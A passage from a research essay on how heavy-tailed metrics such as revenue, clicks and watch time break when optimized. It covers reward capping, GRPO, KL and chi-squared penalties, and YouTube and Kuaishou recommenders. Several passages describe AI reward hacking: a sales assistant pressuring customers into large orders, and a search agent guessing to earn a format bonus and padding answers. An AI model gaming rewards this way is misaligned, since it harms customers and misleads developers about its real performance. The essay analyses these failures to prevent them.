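The most direct test would be to ask the people involved how valuable the results with the highest metric values were. The closest evidence again comes from Facebook. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* how internal surveys asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to judge a post bad if many people had seen it. Zuckerberg (2018) wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, even when people say afterwards that they don't like the posts.

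Both findings suggest that error grows with the metric. Neither gives the share of bad posts among, say, the top one in 10,000, and a post's effect on the world differs from how much its readers enjoyed it. When Facebook demoted posts that users would probably consider bad for the world, people opened the app less often. Session count is much like the metric Bing had chosen as a sign of satisfaction, so it can also mismeasure satisfaction.

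Even clicks can have a heavy-tailed error if a few articles do enormous damage. The error for clicks on those articles is hugely positive because, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of true utility. This error could not be detected from the distribution of clicks.

Several platforms compare behaviour with users' own reports, but over all views rather than the extremes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that asked how well a video matched the viewer's interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matches were matches according to the surveys. With a model trained on the survey answers, the figure rose to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement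 by 5.2%, so satisfaction and engagement can rise together at ordinary levels.

Viewing time can diverge from what viewers value. *CLEAR* (2026) examined Instagram recommendations that matched interests users had declared. Viewers liked 11.55% of these videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, and gave them a much higher ratio of positive to negative feedback through Instagram's content controls. But they spent 10% less time on each one. The comparison was not randomized, but a reward based on viewing time would have favoured the other videos.

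No study seems to have made the same comparison for the top fraction of a percent of views, shares or sales. Even the audit of Twitter's engagement ranking against users' stated preferences, described in a later section, did not isolate such extremes. Ordinary surveys rarely sample them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a platform that shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, because asking more often would annoy people. At that rate, collecting 1,000 questionnaires from the top one in 10,000 views would take two billion views. If the platform instead asked after half of those extreme views, it would need only 20 million views in total, which a large company could easily manage.

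*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that survey responses are sparse and come from a selected group of users. People who watch for eight hours may be more or less likely to reply than others. A five-point survey scale also can't measure how large an extreme value is. It could show how many buyers regretted a $50,000 order, but not whether a satisfied buyer got a thousand times as much value as someone who spent $50. Refunds, complaints and repeat orders over the following year would be more informative for sales.

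### How training changes the mix

Even a good survey of extreme values would describe only the policy running at the time. Suppose that in a million conversations with the shop's base policy, 100 end in an order above $10,000. Ninety of these orders come from companies that needed the equipment, and ten come from customers whom the assistant pressured into buying too much. A survey would show that 90% were sound.

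Training cannot create more companies that need equipment, but it can make the assistant pushier. If the number of pressured orders rises tenfold, to 100, more than half of the large orders will be errors, even though the metric has gone up and the original 90 orders are as good as before. To find out whether extreme values of the metric reflect real value or error, the shop would have to repeat the survey as training proceeds and examine the orders the new policy added.

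## How reward processing and training penalties change the tail

If the shop cannot tell which of its large orders are errors, it can still limit how much any one order counts in training. Developers seldom train on a raw metric. They cap it, take its logarithm, turn it into a yes/no signal or rescale it within a batch, usually to make training more stable. These steps shorten the tail of the reward, but they also change what the policy is trained to maximize.

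### Capping

A capped reward is min(U, c), where the cap c is often a high percentile of the metric. It has no heavy tail, so a tiny divergence can buy only a tiny gain. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two policies give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). If the reward has a range of R, its average can therefore rise by at most

R · √(KL/2).

In the earlier Pareto example with an index of 3, a divergence of 0.0000004 nats was enough to gain 15. With a cap of 100, the same divergence gains less than 0.05.

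The loss from capping depends on how much real revenue lies above the cap. In the table, spending is assumed to follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5.

| Cap at percentile | Cap relative to average spending | Revenue ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 7 times | 14% |
| 99.9th | 33 times | 7% |
| 99.99th | 155 times | 3% |
| 99.999th | 720 times | 1.4% |

In ShareChat's A/B tests, Pokharna and colleagues cap or remove spending above the 99.999th percentile, which typically affects fewer than five users. They keep this step mainly to guard against faulty records. If spending were used as a training reward, a cap that high would still allow exploits worth hundreds of average sales.

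At eBay, Wang and Burke looked for the cap that made the measured effect of a product change most accurate. A low cap reduces noise but discards real differences, so the best cap rose with the number of users and the size of the effect. They found it awkward that, under a cap, a customer who spends a thousand dollars and one who spends over a million could count the same.

They also found that calculating a separate cap for each group can increase false positives. In 500 simulated A/A tests, they first capped each group at its own 99th percentile. The two caps sometimes differed by more than $100, and 79 tests gave false positives, compared with the roughly 50 expected. When both groups shared one cap, 46 tests did.

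A similar mistake in training would be worse. Suppose the shop resets the cap to the 99th percentile of each new batch of conversations. Once more than 1% of them end in a $6,000 hard sell, the cap rises to $6,000 and the hard sell earns its full reward. A cap fixed in advance from the base policy's data avoids this, though it doesn't prevent exploits that stay below the cap.

### When the extremes are real

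Kwa and colleagues object that capping a reward can make it a bad one when true utility has a heavy tail. If designers clipped the stock-trading agent's rewards, for instance, those rewards would not reflect the size of huge gains or losses. Suppose they clip each day's profit to between −$1,000 and $1,000. A strategy that earns $500 on 99 days and loses $100,000 on the hundredth loses an average of $505 a day, but training would favour it because its clipped reward averages a gain of $485.

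Clipping does less harm when the reward is not itself the goal. Kwa and colleagues point to Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

They also warn against bounding the average reward instead of each individual reward. Suppose the shop gives the assistant full credit once average revenue reaches a target and no extra credit for exceeding it. A few extreme orders can still lift the average to the target with almost no divergence. The best penalized policy then leaves ordinary conversations, and V, almost unchanged.

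### Logarithms

If U follows a power law with index α, then P(ln U > y) = P(U > e^y), which is proportional to e^(−αy). The logarithm of a power-law metric therefore has an exponential tail, and the logarithm of a lognormal metric is normally distributed. When many customers buy nothing, analysts use ln(1 + U), which maps zero to zero.

An exponential tail is barely light. With the reward log(1 + U), the optimal policy multiplies each probability by (1 + U)^(1/β), and the average of this factor is finite only if β is greater than 1/α, where α is the tail index of U. If α is 1.5, no optimal policy exists unless β is greater than 2/3.

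ShareChat's analysts found that taking the logarithm was the best way to make their spending data look normally distributed, but they decided against it. Pokharna and colleagues explain that it alters the quantity being estimated and can give the opposite result from raw revenue on whether a change helped or hurt. This can happen when the change makes spending more or less spread out.

Suppose the shop's assistant can use a steady pitch, which brings in $50 from every customer, or a risky pitch, which brings in $10 from 99 customers in 100 and $10,000 from the other. The risky pitch earns more on average, about $110 per customer. But its average logarithm is 2.5, against 3.9 for the steady pitch, so training on logarithms would favor the steady pitch. That is the wrong choice if the $10,000 orders are sound, but the right one if customers return them all.

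### Yes/no signals, ranks and watch time

A yes/no signal ignores the amount altogether. The shop could give a reward of 1 whenever a customer buys something, or train a model to predict the probability of a purchase and use that as the reward. A recommender can combine several such predictions in a weighted sum,

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

which cannot exceed the sum of its positive weights. Exploits can then pay only by being frequent. But the assistant earns as much for selling a $2 cable as for a $900 laptop, and may learn to push cables. If the shop corrects this by multiplying the probability by the predicted size of the order, the heavy tail can return.

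Ranking keeps some information about size. It replaces each reward with the share of the base policy's outcomes that fall below it, so the result is between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution. Like the logarithm, ranking would favor the steady pitch, because it beats the risky one in 99 comparisons out of 100.

When rewards are based on ranks, a policy must diverge far from the base policy to concentrate on extreme outcomes. When β is small, the optimal policy draws about 63% of its outcomes from the top fraction β of the base policy's, at a divergence of about ln(1/β) − 1. Concentrating on the top 0.1% therefore requires a divergence of about 5.9 nats. With a raw heavy-tailed reward, a policy could gain a great deal of reward with almost no divergence.

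However, a policy that strongly optimizes ranks still ends up choosing the outcomes with the highest U. If nearly all of those outcomes have high U because of independent, heavy-tailed error, the average V falls back towards its starting level, as it does under selection. The clearest example is best-of-n sampling, which picks the same answer whether the score is revenue, its logarithm or its rank. A transformation that preserves the order of outcomes can weaken the incentive to pursue extreme errors, but it can't identify which outcomes have them.

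Watch time raises a different problem because longer videos can collect more of it. The simplest correction is to divide the watch time T by the video's length L. Without replays, T/L is at most one. But this ratio favours short videos, because finishing a ten-second clip scores twice as high as watching half of an hour-long lecture. Ranking each view against views of videos of similar length reduces both biases. The Chinese video app Kuaishou also uses a length-corrected signal, which the next section describes.

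### Standardizing rewards within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, samples G answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In its standard form, answer i pushes the policy in proportion to

(rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

In a group of G answers, the largest possible standardized reward is √(G − 1). An answer reaches this limit when it has the highest reward and all the others tie. If its standardized reward is z, each of the others is −z/(G − 1), and the squares must sum to G, which gives z = √(G − 1). With 16 answers, the limit is about 3.9. If 15 conversations bring in no money, the sixteenth gets this value whether it ends in a $20 sale or a $100,000 sale.

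This limits how much one enormous reward can change the policy, but it can also reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose each group has 16 similar customers, and the assistant uses the steady pitch on eight and the risky pitch on the other eight. About 92% of groups contain no $10,000 order, and in those the steady pitch scores +1 and the risky one −1. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one, and the risky pitch that won it scores about +3.9 while every other conversation scores about −0.26. Across all groups, the steady pitch averages about +0.9 and the risky one about −0.9, so training favours the steady pitch even though it earns less than half as much on average.

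Live outcomes are also hard to group this way. A developer can give a model the same mathematics problem 16 times, but a real customer has each conversation only once. If the shop groups different customers together, the company buyer's conversation may score highest regardless of what the assistant said.

Several recent training recipes subtract the group's average reward but no longer divide by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how Amazon trained an open language model, explains this choice for a web-search agent whose answers another model grades from 0 to 1. Division removes the size of the difference between grades, so a single answer that beats the rest by 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one that beats them by 1. Noise in the grades can then affect training as much as a real solution. Without division, the agent scored higher at every matched evaluation, reaching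 64.8% on held-out questions, compared with 58.7% with division.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open language model, omits the division because dividing gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, also omits it. The choice may hardly matter with yes/no rewards. In an experiment from *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), peak accuracy on competition mathematics was about 37% with the division and 38% without it.

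Removing the division would matter a great deal for sales. A $100,000 order alongside 15 conversations that brought in nothing would get a value of 93,750 instead of 3.9. A developer who copied a recipe made for automatic checkers would lose the division, which is one of the few steps that restrain a heavy-tailed reward.

### KL penalties in current training

Whether developers still use a KL penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical when training on human feedback, because a policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization.

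Many developers leave out the penalty when rewards come from automatic checkers. *Olmo 3* describes this as common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* was trained without the penalty because a second copy of the model did not fit in the processors' memory. *SAGE* (2026) lists other methods that remove, weaken or replace it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

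Some developers keep the penalty for stability rather than to guard against a bad reward. In small controlled experiments from *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, not from the original base policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also finds that a penalty can stabilize learning from outdated data, but that some ways of estimating the divergence push the policy in a systematically wrong direction. The penalty that developers implement is therefore not always the one the theorem assumes.

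The penalties that remain can be very weak. Amazon's search agent used a coefficient of 0.001, which made its choices drift towards randomness more slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1, one point of reward outweighs the penalty on any amount below 1,000 nats.

The last stage of the *Rufus-Air* recipe trains the model on a reward model's raw, unbounded scores. Amazon's researchers put this stage last to give the model less time to exploit the scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces such reward models with a language model that grades answers against written criteria.

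The good results without a penalty come mostly from bounded rewards that are usually right. They tell us little about revenue, which is neither.

### A penalty on the chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)².

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the trained policy's actions, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If training makes an action a million times as likely, the ratio is a million but its logarithm is only 13.8.

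The benefit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Let the error X have mean μ and standard deviation σ under the base policy. Its average then rises by

Σ π₀(a) · (X(a) − μ) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1) ≤ σ · √χ².

Any gain in U beyond σ√χ² must therefore be a gain in V. Laidlaw and colleagues state this in terms of the correlation r between U and V under the base policy, which must be positive:

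gain in V / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U / σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof applies the same inequality to U/σ_U − r · V/σ_V, which has a variance of 1 − r². If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and U rises by 0.8 standard deviations, V must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With the same r and χ², the theorem doesn't guarantee that V rises if U rises by less than 0.6 standard deviations. Unlike the reassuring results for KL penalties, the theorem doesn't require error and value to be independent.

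But it does require finite variances. Suppose the reward follows a Pareto distribution with index α and a minimum of 1, and a policy raises the probability of outcomes above t from t^(−α) to c/t. For large t, the chi-squared divergence is about

(c/t)² / t^(−α) = c² · t^(α − 2).

This grows with t when α is above 2 and shrinks to zero when α is below 2. Every policy in the table gains about 15.

| Tail index | Outcomes made more likely | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
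|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 3 | above 1 million | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1.5 | above 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | above 1 million | 0.00004 | 0.025 |

The exploits that incur only a small penalty in the KL theorem incur an extremely large one when the tail index is 3. If the index is 1.5, the penalty stays small and catastrophic Goodhart is possible again. The indices for eBay spending, product outcomes at Amazon, views at Snap and Bing's success rate are all below 2, so none of them supports assuming a finite variance, though only the Bing figure comes close to measuring the tail across actions.

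Capping the reward restores the guarantee, because a bounded reward has a finite variance, but the standard deviation then depends on the cap. With a tail index of 1.5 and a cap of one million, the standard deviation is about 63. In a sample of 1,000 outcomes, the largest value would typically be about 100, and the estimated standard deviation would be around 5. The theorem sets the strength of the penalty in proportion to the standard deviation, so a designer who relied on the sample would make the penalty more than ten times too weak.

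Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps, which kept the other traffic fast. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

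| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Diabetes care (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared, on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tried |

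For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty outperforms the KL penalty by 0.13, which is less than the spread of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. It made a larger difference whether the penalty applied to the policy's actions or to the situations it reaches. In diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches can prevent this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement in general. The same problem could affect a sales conversation, in which a little extra pressure in each message adds up.

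Developers cannot calculate the penalty on situations directly, so they must train another network to estimate it. In the experiments, each penalty's strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a real designer cannot do. The experiments also did not test how the results depend on the tail of the errors.

### Changing the metric itself

Caps and penalties limit the damage from a bad metric but don't improve the metric itself. Designers can also revise the metric when they notice it no longer tracks value, as Bing did with its count of queries.

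The *Rufus-Air* project made two such revisions. Its search agent got a bonus for answering in the required format, and learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The researchers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool uses for any positive reward. They concede that an agent could still make a couple of pointless searches and then answer from memory, so they check its records for this behavior. In another stage, the reward included a list of optional qualities, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible. When the list contained only requirements, answers became shorter during training.

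Both faults were common enough to notice. Rarer ones can escape notice, so revision works best alongside a cap.

Surveys limit the size of errors, since no answer on a five-point scale can be wrong by more than four points. Meta's ranking model trained on survey answers raised both satisfaction and engagement. But too few people answer surveys to score every action, so the policy has to optimize a model's predictions of their answers, which can be inaccurate on some material. When Amazon's researchers tried a more varied set of prompts, their reward model scored the answers unreliably, and the language model became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

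A company can test the whole system by keeping a random group of users on the old policy for months and comparing them with everyone else. This long-term holdout can reveal harm that a short test misses. Spending is a poor outcome for this comparison because detecting a small change in it takes too many customers. Wang and Burke's 7.5% limit was for two million customers per group, and if the tail index is 1.5, detecting a 1% change would take about 840 million per group. By contrast, if 30% of customers normally return within a year, two million per group are enough to detect a relative change of about 0.3% in the share who return.

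ShareChat made its spending tests far more sensitive by analysing the biggest spenders as a separate group and adjusting for past spending. With 10% of traffic, the smallest detectable effect fell from about 136% to about 10%. Of the effects found in the first week, 91% had the same direction in the second, which is useful evidence that they weren't due to chance. But two weeks is too short to show whether customers regret what they bought. Pokharna and colleagues acknowledge that the new metric is relatively insensitive to effects confined to the biggest spenders. A policy could gain most from exploits that target these customers, so ShareChat also shows its teams raw revenue.

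## What optimizing clicks and watch time did to recommender systems

Clicks and the watch times of single views have light tails, but optimizing them can still fail to increase the value viewers get. YouTube has changed its metric more than once because people clicked on or watched things they did not value. Training can lead a recommender to favor a kind of video that earns more reward than it deserves. Creators, whose income depends on recommendations, can also exploit the metric by making videos to suit it.

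### Views and misleading thumbnails

In early 2011, YouTube's search and recommendation team cared most about the number of views, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director responsible. To maximize clicks, his engineers applied machine learning to the recommendations, and views surged. But viewers often hopped from video to video without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch, with a title about a knockout, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If she tried four such videos before finding the footage, YouTube counted five views, although only the last was worth anything to her.

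Some creators made a living from misleading videos that the algorithm recommended. After YouTube changed its metric, one phoned Goodrow and said he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. The error came from a small loss repeated over many views, much as with Upworthy's clickbait headlines. No single view was extreme, since each added only one to the count.

Clicks can mislead in the same way outside video. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions to customers. A suggestion can attract clicks even if the assistant cannot answer it, so the paper used a language model to score whether each suggestion was answerable, accurate and informative, and multiplied the three scores to get the reward. In a live test, the final system raised page views in the chat by 6.81% and the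 value of sales by 12.81% over a baseline that also used reinforcement learning. The paper did not test a version rewarded for clicks, so the result does not show how much harm clicks would have done.

### The change to watch time

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. YouTube told creators that year that its earlier system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged. The new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos.

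The fall in views is only a rough measure of how common the exploit was, because people who watch longer videos also have less time to start others.

Accounts differ on what happened to total viewing. YouTube told creators that it rose immediately, and Goodrow also remembers a significant increase. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that total time on the site had fallen along with views since January, while average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. That is a 17% increase, but after a 20% fall in views, each view would have to last 25% longer to keep the total constant. Business Insider cites a much larger increase, from one minute to four within a year. These figures probably measure different things. The accounts agree that people clicked less and watched each video for longer, but they do not establish whether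 people watched more in total.

Watch time also suited YouTube's business, because people who stay longer see more ads. Goodrow thought it was a better estimate than clicks of the value viewers were getting. This is plausible when someone abandons a misleading video after ten seconds, but less so when they sit through nine minutes of filler to reach the one minute they wanted.

### How YouTube trained on watch time

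Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a system with two stages. One neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second ranks them. The ranking network learns to distinguish showings that led to a click from those that did not. Each showing without a click has a weight of one, and each click has a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. If a video has N showings and k clicks with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the network learns the odds

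(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

When clicks are rare, this is close to the average watch time per showing. The table applies the formula to three invented videos with 1,000 showings each.

| Video | Clicks | Average time per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 60 | 30 seconds | 1.9 |
| Honest and short | 20 | 5 minutes | 6.1 |
| Honest and long | 20 | 20 minutes | 24.5 |

Ranking by watch time instead of clicks moves the misleading video from first place to last. But it also gives the long video four times the score of the short one, even if the long video only takes longer to make the same point.

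YouTube also trained the network that picks candidate videos on the same number of examples from every user, which kept a small group of very active viewers from dominating the training. This equal weighting improved results in live tests.

Covington and Adams also describe an exploit that did not involve creators. They trained the candidate network to predict which video a user would watch next. If the user had just searched for "taylor swift", the best prediction was a video from the search results, so the network would fill the homepage with results the user had already seen. These predictions scored well on the training task but made a very bad homepage. The engineers fixed this by hiding the order of past searches from the network. The fault would have affected anyone who had recently searched for something, so ordinary testing could reveal it.

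### Padded and mass-produced videos

Creators adapted to watch time almost immediately. YouTube's 2012 explanation says that some shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire, because a sketch that drags on loses its audience. That risk discourages padding, but only weakly in videos whose viewers are waiting for an answer or a result. YouTube gave no figures for how common either tactic was.

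Better evidence on mass production comes from Kuaishou, the Chinese video app. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a significant share of Kuaishou's creators are content farms, which mostly recut and repost existing videos of uneven quality. The first version of OneRec, a model that generates recommendations directly, learned from a reward model that combined predictions of several kinds of engagement. It did better than the older system on many business metrics, but without a separate filter it also showed significantly more content from the farms.

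Kuaishou's engineers set a target for the farms' share of recommendations and reduced the reward for farm videos whenever the share exceeded it. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed about the same. The farms' videos therefore held viewers about as well as the videos that replaced them, so rewarding watch time did little to favor original work. The harm came from many mediocre videos rather than a few terrible ones. The correction works only if Kuaishou can recognize a farm, so operators gain by making their videos look original.

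Software that generates video makes this kind of production cheaper, so what platforms pay for matters more. In August 2026, RedShark News reported that YouTube would count a view from the first frame of any video, with no minimum watch time. This count is easy to inflate because a viewer who swipes away immediately still adds to it. But YouTube still bases creators' earnings on "engaged" views and watch hours, so a channel that publishes thousands of videos that viewers immediately swipe away from would get many views but earn little money.

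### Satisfaction surveys and demotion

In a history of its recommender, YouTube acknowledges that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who were not asked or did not answer. YouTube tests the model on survey answers kept out of the training data, but this test can't show how well the model predicts the opinions of people who never answer surveys.

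Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube did not disclose whether it had abandoned watch time as a metric. Valued watch time still measures minutes, so an hour-long video rated four stars counts 60 times as much as a one-minute video rated five.

Viewers can also give high ratings to misleading videos. YouTube acknowledges that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. Viewers who believe a false claim cannot report that it misled them, and the survey does not cover the people they go on to persuade. YouTube therefore sometimes overrides its engagement signals. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful, and models trained on their judgements find similar videos to demote. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time viewers spent watching such videos through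 recommendations, from channels they did not subscribe to, fell by 70%.

In an earlier correction, in 2015, YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos that it had noticed on people's homepages. It reports that demoting this kind of content raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. So a system meant to increase watch time had been recommending videos that reduced it. These videos probably added watch time at first but made people less likely to return in the following weeks. If so, the metric was wrong even as a measure of YouTube's own long-run watch time, and a short test would have missed this, as one did with Bing's ranking fault.

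People can also move to content the correction does not cover. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2021), Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues studied links to YouTube on other platforms after the 2019 change. Sharing of videos labelled as conspiracy content fell, but sharing of other conspiracy-oriented content rose. The 70% fall in recommended viewing therefore overstates how much the change reduced the spread of conspiracy content.

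### Whether recommendations promote extreme videos

Critics have long argued that maximizing watch time leads viewers to ever more extreme videos. In a thesis, Tomkins quotes a finding by Ribeiro and colleagues that "users consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content". This migration alone does not prove that recommendations cause it, because people who become interested in extreme ideas may search for them on their own.

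Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching, including misinformation, violence and inappropriate cartoons presented as children's videos. YouTube had recommended the videos in 71% of the reports, and Mozilla blames the algorithm. But according to Brookings, around 70% of all YouTube views come from recommendations, so recommended videos would account for about that share of the reports even if they were no worse than the rest. The volunteers also chose to join a project about bad recommendations, so their reports cannot show how common such videos are for ordinary viewers.

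Other evidence points to a smaller group of viewers. Pixel Envy's *Nuance in the YouTube Rabbit Hole* discusses a study that found YouTube rarely recommends conspiracy theories or extreme bigotry to people who have shown little interest in them, and that these people seldom follow those recommendations. Volunteers who already held bigoted views or followed fringe channels were far more likely to seek out such videos or have YouTube recommend them.

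Auditors struggle to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices, because nobody observes what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Researchers can use automated accounts that follow fixed rules, but the results depend on whom the accounts imitate. Accounts that imitate typical viewers miss the rare people who watch a lot of extreme content, while accounts that watch only extreme content lead researchers to overestimate how much of it real people see.

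YouTube says it has found no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, whereas Zuckerberg reported the opposite about posts on Facebook. YouTube adds that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos and that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. Both points could be true even if the videos harm that small portion. A recommender that knows each user's history can show such videos only to people who will watch them for hours, just as the shop's assistant could use its most aggressive sales tactics only on company buyers.

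Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary viewers generally drift towards extremism, but it doesn't rule out serious effects on a few. If those effects occur, the error is extreme even though the metric's value is ordinary, because an hour of conspiracy videos counts as the same watch time as an hour of cooking videos.

### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

The systems described so far mostly predict clicks or watch time and rank videos by the prediction. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) instead used reinforcement learning to train one of the models that pick candidates for YouTube's homepage and its list of related videos. The reward combined different kinds of user activity over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, and it was zero if the user did not click the video.

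The model had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Chen and colleagues illustrate why this is difficult with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Simple training on these logs makes each item's new probability proportional to its reward times its old probability. The average reward rises only from 4 to 5.5, and the best item gets less than 5% of the showings. To correct this, they weight each logged result by π/β, the probability of the recommendation under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With this weighting, the simulated policy learns to choose the best item every time.

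These weights can turn a light-tailed reward into a heavy-tailed one. If the old policy showed a video to one user in 10,000 and the new policy would show it to one in 100, one long viewing session on that video is counted 100 times. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy may have overfitted to a few videos that happened to earn a high reward, which is the winner's curse again. The damage came from a few extreme values, but these were due to luck rather than a real exploit. Adding a KL penalty towards the old policy brought no further benefit.

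A second correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. A policy trained to find the single best video puts nearly all its probability there, which is wasteful when the page has room for more. The top-K correction multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)^(K − 1),

where π is the video's current probability and K is the number of recommendations. The factor approaches zero once a video is likely to appear on the page, which lets other good videos gain probability.

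| Change tested on live users | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from randomized recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Weighting by π/β | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on the weights | −0.52% | not reported |

YouTube tested each improvement against a system that already included the previous ones, so the gains cannot be added up, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes.

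The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more. This is doubtful because viewing time did not change significantly, and more clicks without more watching was the pattern that had led YouTube to stop optimizing for views in 2012. A more favourable explanation is that people may have sampled more widely, since the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos nearly tripled. Survey answers could have distinguished the two explanations, but the published results include none. A reward that covers at most ten hours also cannot measure whether people later regretted the time they spent watching or came back the following week.

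### User feedback and reward models at Kuaishou

Kuaishou tested rewards from user behaviour more directly in the second version of its recommender. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that a policy can exploit flaws in a reward model, and that defining the reward by what users do can avoid this. Kuaishou's engineers trained the recommender separately on each kind of reward and compared the resulting models on live users.

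The feedback reward is based on playing time, corrected for the length of the video. Each view is scored by the share of the user's past views of similarly long videos that lasted no longer than this one. If a user watches 50 seconds of a one-minute video, and 80% of her past views of such videos lasted 50 seconds or less, the score is 0.8. The top-scoring quarter of views in each batch earn +1, views the user marks with "dislike" earn −1, and all others earn zero. These fixed values prevent any single view from dominating the training, but a trick that keeps many people watching slightly longer than usual still earns reward, whatever they think of it afterwards.

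In the first experiment, the engineers compared training on recommendations from Kuaishou's older system with training that also used OneRec's own recommendations. In the second, they compared the feedback reward, the reward model, and a mixture of both. All figures are changes relative to the first version of OneRec on the main Kuaishou app.

| Training | Time in app | Watch time | Videos viewed | Likes | Comments |
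|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test: feedback, older system's data | +0.17% | +1.05% | −0.90% | −0.19% | −4.98% |
| First test: feedback, own data added | +0.23% | +0.65% | +0.72% | +2.90% | +6.39% |
| Second test: reward model | +0.27% | +0.54% | +0.51% | +6.55% | +15.47% |
| Second test: feedback, own data added | +0.30% | +0.61% | +0.65% | +2.44% | +0.94% |
| Second test: both rewards | +0.28% | +0.12% | +0.65% | +7.01% | +8.76% |

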